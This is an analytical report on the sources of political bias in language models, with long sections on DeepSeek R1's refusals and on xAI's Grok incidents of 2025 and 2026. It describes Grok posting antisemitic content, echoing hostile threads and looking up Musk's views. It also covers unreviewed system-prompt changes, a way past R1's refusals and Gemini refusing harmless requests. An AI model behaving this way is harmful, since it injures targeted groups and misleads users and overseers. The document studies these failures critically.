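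State media can also affect answers without any training. Li and colleagues supplied models with articles from one country's state media alongside questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, found that AI systems favoured a country's state-controlled outlets when the prompt was in that country's language. The seven systems in the study included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, whose American developers have no obvious wish to promote foreign governments. The supply of freely available text in each language is a much more plausible explanation for this pattern than the developers' politics.

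The language of the prompt is a separate influence from the developer. In the geopolitical tests by Bladon and Bent, Mistral favoured France when prompted in French but not in English. Both answers came from the same weights, so a change in the company's beliefs can't explain the difference. But the company decides which languages to include in training and which answers to reward in each, so its choices could still make the difference larger or smaller.

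### Raters and deliberate choices

Human raters can pass on political views that the company's leaders do not share. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback matched the views of liberal and highly educated people more closely than base models did. The raters may have held those views themselves. The example answers used in training may also have contributed, since political documents in Olmo 3's post-training data leaned heavily left.

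A political preference can appear even when developers train for something that sounds neutral. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then tested them on political statements. The models tended to score left-leaning statements higher, although the researchers had tried to exclude political content from the training data. The cause might be leftover political content, patterns of style or associations from pretraining, any of which could produce this preference without anyone intending it.

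Sometimes a developer's choice is easier to identify. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people when users asked for German soldiers from the Second World War. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Google's decision to value diversity in pictures therefore changed the output, but Google didn't intend these pictures, and it stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

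Other developers state the values they want their models to have. Buyl and colleagues note that the makers of Teuken, a German model, designed it to reflect European values better than models centred on English. Its French and Spanish answers were clear outliers in the progressive direction. Apertus has a published charter, and xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025. These cases are the best ones for studying the effect of developers' views, because investigators can compare a model's behaviour with and without a known decision.

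### Where DeepSeek's refusals come from

DeepSeek R1 became known in January 2025 for refusing to discuss subjects such as the 1989 massacre in Tiananmen Square. Reports conflict about where the refusals come from. CSET reported them only on DeepSeek's own service, but other researchers found that the model's weights produce them too. In *R1dacted*, Ali Naseh and colleagues (2025) collected politically sensitive questions that R1 refused and other models answered, and concluded that training choices had probably shaped this behaviour.

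The two accounts fit together if DeepSeek used both methods. In its app, users sometimes saw R1 begin an answer before a short apology replaced it. A filter outside the model is the obvious explanation. But copies running on other companies' computers, without DeepSeek's filter, could also skip R1's usual written reasoning and give a brief refusal or repeat the official Chinese position.

In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer such questions. This is further evidence that the refusals did not come only from the app, since Perplexity could otherwise have run the original weights.

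The conflicting reports may also come from testing different models. The smaller "R1" versions that fit on a home computer are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The wording also matters, since making R1 start with its usual reasoning often gets past a refusal. One successful answer from a downloaded copy therefore doesn't show that the full model's weights are free of political training. A fair check would use the full-sized weights and include similar questions about other countries.

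Even refusals in the weights don't show what DeepSeek's staff believe. Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company has a legal reason to train for these refusals whether or not its founders agree with them. Government policy, rather than the developers' ideology, may also explain part of the difference that Buyl and colleagues found between Chinese and American models.

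### The dispute over neutral AI

In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that distorts answers, and cites Gemini's historical pictures as one example of distortion.

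Supporters of the order have a reasonable concern. Several studies have found that popular models lean left on American politics, and members of both parties noticed it in the study Harrison describes. A government has good reason to avoid software that quietly favours one party when it summarises public comments or answers citizens' questions. The same concern applies to Grok's preference for Republicans, given how much its owner has spent on their campaigns.

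The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under this wording, the cause of a political leaning matters as much as the leaning itself. If GPT-6.1 Sol's preference for Democrats came from web text and raters' habits, OpenAI might not have encoded it intentionally. A company that deliberately gave its model conservative instructions might also comply if it published them. To enforce the rule, an agency would have to establish how a preference arose, which outsiders usually cannot do without the company's records.

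In an article from The Conversation, which Social Science Space republished as *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias* (2025), Declan Humphreys argues that the order contradicts itself because a government cannot demand unbiased AI while also dictating how AI should discuss DEI. He considers AI free of ideology a fantasy.

Buyl and colleagues argue more generally that a rule requiring neutrality lets whoever enforces it impose their own version, because people from different cultures disagree about what counts as neutral on a given issue. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Even presenting several viewpoints requires choosing which to include and how much space to give each. The researchers would rather have regulators require openness about design choices and prevent a few companies from dominating the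 market. De Bie compares this with press freedom, which protects newspapers without requiring each one to be neutral.

This argument is convincing against a single universal standard, but it doesn't make every complaint about bias meaningless. People who disagree about taxes can still agree that a model should not write a flattering poem about one party's candidate and refuse to write one about the other's. Researchers can test a model for this kind of unequal treatment even if nobody can define perfect neutrality.

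AI companies have begun to test their own models for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 prompts, some neutral and some emotionally loaded, on 100 topics. The test checked, among other things, whether ChatGPT expressed political opinions of its own or covered only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. The following month, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. The scores for even-handed treatment were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

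Such scores are useful, but each company chose its own test, and Anthropic used one of its own models as the main judge. The scores also don't predict what a model will do when someone insists that it choose a side. A model could help both sides equally well and still name the same party every time. When Convovo tested the newer GPT and Grok models, they named the same party almost every time.

Some improvement is possible without settling the philosophical question. Harrison reports that researchers could prompt many models to take a more neutral stance, and that users trusted the resulting answers more. This suggests that Democrats and Republicans can agree on some improvements, but it doesn't prove that the answers are balanced, because people may prefer a cautious tone.

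The comparison with the press also has a practical limit. Newspaper readers can usually find out who owns a paper, and they can all read the same articles. A chatbot may answer each user differently, and users cannot always see everything that shapes its answers, such as the 1,240 tokens that xAI added to Convovo's questions. De Bie's proposal to leave models free to differ works only if users can find out how the models differ, so it depends on the openness that he and his colleagues recommend.

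## What caused the Grok incidents, and how far do they trace to xAI's choices?

xAI's choices contributed to all of Grok's best-known failures in 2025, though in different ways. In February and May, someone added a political instruction to the system prompt. In July, when Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed old instructions that had returned by mistake, but those instructions might have done little harm in another company's model. Grok 4's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions probably came from training.

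Musk owns xAI and the social network X, where Grok has an account that replies publicly to anyone who tags it. He promoted Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". The public account and the private Grok app can behave differently because they run with different instructions.

### Two changes to the system prompt

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and thought the change would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

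The evidence that the system prompt was the cause is very good here, because the instruction describes exactly what Grok did and the company confirmed it. Only Babuschkin's word supports the claim about Musk. VentureBeat quotes a former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, who asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review.

On 14 May, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a baseless claim that Musk had promoted. When one user asked about a pitcher's pay, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers and never mentioned baseball. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within hours and that many had been deleted. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response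 on a political topic, but it did not name the person responsible.

The fact that Grok's replies were off-topic supports this explanation. If Grok had picked up the claim from its training text, it should have repeated it mainly when people asked about South Africa. An instruction placed before every question could easily affect answers about baseball too. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions. He said that if a prompt was the cause, xAI had not tested it enough.

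xAI also said that whoever made the change had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

### The antisemitic posts of July

In June, Grok had said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. The statement was accurate, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

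On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company added two instructions to the published system prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated.

The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok treated the surname as part of a pattern, using the phrase "every damn time", a neo-Nazi meme about Jewish names. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

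xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, and many people concluded that it had caused the posts. At the end of the week, however, xAI blamed different instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it said, a change to the software that feeds posts to Grok had started adding a set of discarded instructions. This continued for 16 hours, until the company switched off Grok's replies on X.

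xAI's engineers then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. They identified three lines as the main cause:

- one told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering;
- one told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

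According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. The company deleted all the lines and simulated the threads that had triggered Grok's posts to check that the problem was gone.

xAI's tests are potentially stronger evidence than a match between an instruction and a behaviour, because the engineers changed the suspected cause and observed the result. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *No, Grok, No* that the private Grok app reportedly behaved normally at the time, which also points to something specific to the public account. But xAI did not say how many tests it ran, how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, or whether the tests included the "politically incorrect" instruction, which was in the prompt during the same hours. If either instruction alone was enough to cause the posts, removing one at a time would miss both.

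Outsiders could not repeat the experiment from the published prompts. Simon Willison, in his weblog posts tagged "grok", found no trace of the line about offending people in the prompts' history. Another discarded line, which called Grok "extremely skeptical", matches the prompts described in The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, so at least part of the set was probably as old as xAI said.

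The faulty code may not explain everything. According to VentureBeat, Grok told users after the 4 July update that Jewish executives dominated the major Hollywood studios and that critics thought this filled films with progressive ideology. These replies seem to have come before the worst posts. If Grok wrote them before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the discarded instructions cannot have caused them. Mowshowitz quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and noticed that an earlier change had removed warnings about posts on X and web search results. Without those warnings, Grok may have treated whatever it retrieved as reliable.

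xAI's statements also changed. On 8 July, it spoke of updating the model where "training could be improved". In its later explanation, it called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

### Why the same sentence might be harmless in another model

Mowshowitz was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame a prompt alone. He argued that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, this suggested that xAI took a looser approach to safety than its competitors. Both men relied on experience with other models, and neither reported testing the line in them.

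The argument is plausible because a system prompt changes the odds of an answer, so its effect depends on the original odds. If an instruction multiplied the odds of a hateful reply by 100, a model that would otherwise write one such reply in 1,000 would do so about 9% of the time, while a model that would otherwise write one in a million would do so about once in 10,000. These figures are invented, but they show how prompt and weights interact, much as architecture and data do, so that the same instruction could cause a scandal in one chatbot and go unnoticed in another.

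Grok's training data included posts from X, one of several things that could have made hateful output more likely. Solomon Messing of New York University, a former Twitter employee, told Engadget (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*) that a model can imitate hateful content from its pretraining data. But a gradual change in X's users would not explain why Grok became so antisemitic after one update. Messing considered a change in training a more likely cause than the prompt line. He said this before xAI gave its own explanation, the discarded instructions, so he was not comparing training with that.

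Post-training may also have contributed. Walls read Musk's posts as a sign that xAI was fine-tuning the model, and Mowshowitz suggested that clumsy fine-tuning against "wokeness" could have caused emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code did in other models. Mowshowitz also quoted an AI developer who posts as Roon as saying that using a prompt to move a model to the right makes it incoherent. Roon thought that doing it properly would normally take thousands of well-judged example answers, though newer techniques might need fewer. No outsider has tested whether fine-tuning contributed. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company no points on disclosure of which data from its own products it used in training.

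A missing safeguard is easier to identify. Messing said that he would have trained the model against hateful replies and run a separate detector to catch any that remained. The antisemitic posts had already spread by the time xAI announced that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X.

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, provides a rough comparison. Its system prompt still contained the "politically incorrect" instruction when Willison (2025), in *Grok*, obtained it two days later. That instruction alone was therefore not enough to produce posts like those of 8 July in every setting. But The Intercept reports that Grok 4 replied "Jews" when asked for a one-word answer about which group was mainly responsible for mass migration to the West. Such a question pushes a model to blame someone, and one answer is weak evidence of how often Grok 4 would reply this way.

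### Looking up Musk's opinion

Within about a day of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

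Neither the system prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk, at least in the versions Grok showed Willison. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok instead consulted a range of sources and produced a table of arguments. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and used his views in place of its own, and he thought xAI had probably not intended this.

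xAI gave almost the same explanation on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Although xAI fixed the problem in the prompt, the cause was probably elsewhere. The habit most likely came from the weights, and live search gave it Musk's posts to copy.

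It is unclear what in training produced the habit. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read suggests that the model learned to identify with Musk, perhaps from the many texts that describe Grok as sharing his personality. Musk encouraged the comparison when he launched Grok. In early July, the public account answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as Musk. Read thinks the same identification helped produce the antisemitic posts, but this is speculation.

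Web search also meant that Grok's old posts could affect the new model without further training. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched online, found the jokes about MechaHitler made in reaction to those posts, and repeated the name. xAI instructed it to stop relying on outside sources about its own identity.

### Three explanations for the same record

Aaron Snoswell, a researcher in AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, treats Grok as an accidental demonstration of how developers build their values into AI. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, he describes how they can do this, from selecting pretraining data to filtering answers. On fine-tuning, he cites a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI told its human tutors to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". He considers Musk both more honest than his competitors, because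 his influence is visible, and more deceptive, because he calls Grok neutral.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes an experiment in which the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the system prompts xAI had adopted at different times. By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). On about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion, it had moved to the left. If the underlying model stayed the same, the prompts caused these shifts. The *Times* also found that some of xAI's changes followed complaints by Musk. This is better evidence of his influence than a match between Grok's politics and his own, though his control over the result was limited.

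Snoswell's account is less convincing for the Hitler posts. The posts fit xAI's wish to offend "politically correct" people, but not its stated aim of truthful answers, and xAI had to shut off its product and apologise for it. Snoswell also thought the published lines about politically incorrect claims and media bias were likely key factors, while xAI's tests pointed to other factors.

xAI's own explanation accounts best for the timing. It also explains why the private app was reportedly unaffected, assuming the app and the public account used the same model. Walls suspected that the public account was already running Grok 4. If so, the two also differed in their weights, and the comparison doesn't isolate the instructions. In any case, a bug in the code cannot remove xAI's responsibility for the text that the bug restored. Somebody had written an instruction to offend people, and someone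 at xAI had presumably once thought it suitable for Grok.

Beacken and Becker argue in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch* (2025) that Grok reflects X, where they say hate speech often wins attention. xAI's findings partly support this, since the discarded instructions told Grok to match the tone of the thread. Musk likewise said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it, and messages to Grok can contain instructions that a screenshot doesn't show. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

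Older chatbots show that this kind of failure does not require a developer hostile to "woke" AI. Microsoft's Tay praised Hitler within hours of its release on Twitter in 2016, after users set out to corrupt it. In 2022, Meta's BlenderBot said it was "not implausible" that Jewish people control the economy. However, xAI had told Grok to fit in with the posts it was answering on X, so the platform's influence resulted partly from the company's own decision.

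### Intending an output, making it likely and failing to test

The clearest case of xAI intending Grok's behaviour is a persona whose prompt includes the line "You are a crazy conspiracist" and an instruction to have wild theories about everything. 404 Media found the text exposed on Grok's website. When that persona claims that a secret cabal runs the world, it is following its developers' instructions.

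A developer can also choose a policy that makes a harmful output likely without wanting that output. Google did this in February 2024, when its attempt to make Gemini's pictures more diverse also affected pictures of historical subjects such as German soldiers. Google said the model had separately become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Six months later, Google brought back pictures of people for some users, with a newer image model.

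Google was correcting for too little diversity and xAI for what Musk saw as left-wing bias, but they made a similar mistake. Each company tried to correct one fault with a rule that also affected requests where it did harm. Grok's output was more serious, since it recommended Hitler as the answer to a supposed problem with Jews, while Gemini's pictures misrepresented history.

The third kind of responsibility is negligence, such as releasing a change without adequate tests. xAI says it normally tests Grok, with its system prompt and tools, against the kinds of users found on X, but it does not explain why those tests did not stop the July update. The July failure is harder to excuse because the company knew after February and May that a few lines of text could cause a public scandal. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI then launched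 its next model without publishing the results of safety tests.

| Case | Did someone intend the output? | Policy that made it likely | Failure of testing or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, misinformation | Yes, an employee according to xAI | None established | Nobody approved the change |
| May, South Africa | A political response, yes, but probably not in answers about baseball | None established | The change bypassed review |
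| July, antisemitic posts | No evidence | Telling Grok to offend and to match users' tone | Old instructions returned and no filter stopped the posts |
| Grok 4, Musk's opinions | No evidence | Possibly presenting Grok as like Musk | Users found the habit within about a day |
| Gemini's pictures | No | Showing a range of people | Google missed requests where a range made no sense |

An unauthorised change can still result from the company's choices. If one employee can rewrite the instructions of a chatbot used by millions, the company has either chosen that arrangement or failed to prevent it. The February and May cases are therefore good evidence that xAI's controls were weak, but poor evidence of what the company as a whole wanted Grok to say.

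### Later findings about Grok

Grok 4's political views may be less distinctive than its reputation suggests. PsyPost reports that Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia compared it with models including GPT-5, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that its views on contested topics were much like theirs. His finding is compatible with the rightward shift that the *New York Times* measured, because a model that starts on the left can move right and still end up near its competitors. The finding is harder to reconcile with Grok 4.7's strong preference for Republicans in October 2026, but Grok 4.7 was a newer model, and in that test it had to name a candidate and could search the web.

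In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked Grok last and Claude first of six models at detecting antisemitism, anti-Zionism and extremism. *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* (Swindle, 2026) lists the other four. Tom's Guide reported that Grok had particular trouble keeping track of context over long conversations and analysing harmful images and documents. The ranking suggests that xAI's fixes in July had not solved the wider problem, but it cannot show whether the weakness comes from Grok's training data or from too little safety training.

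That winter, users also asked Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of women and children, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts drew attention to the feature. X then restricted the feature to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, and later said it would block requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. The company could have set these limits before it released the feature, whatever in training had made Grok able to produce such pictures.
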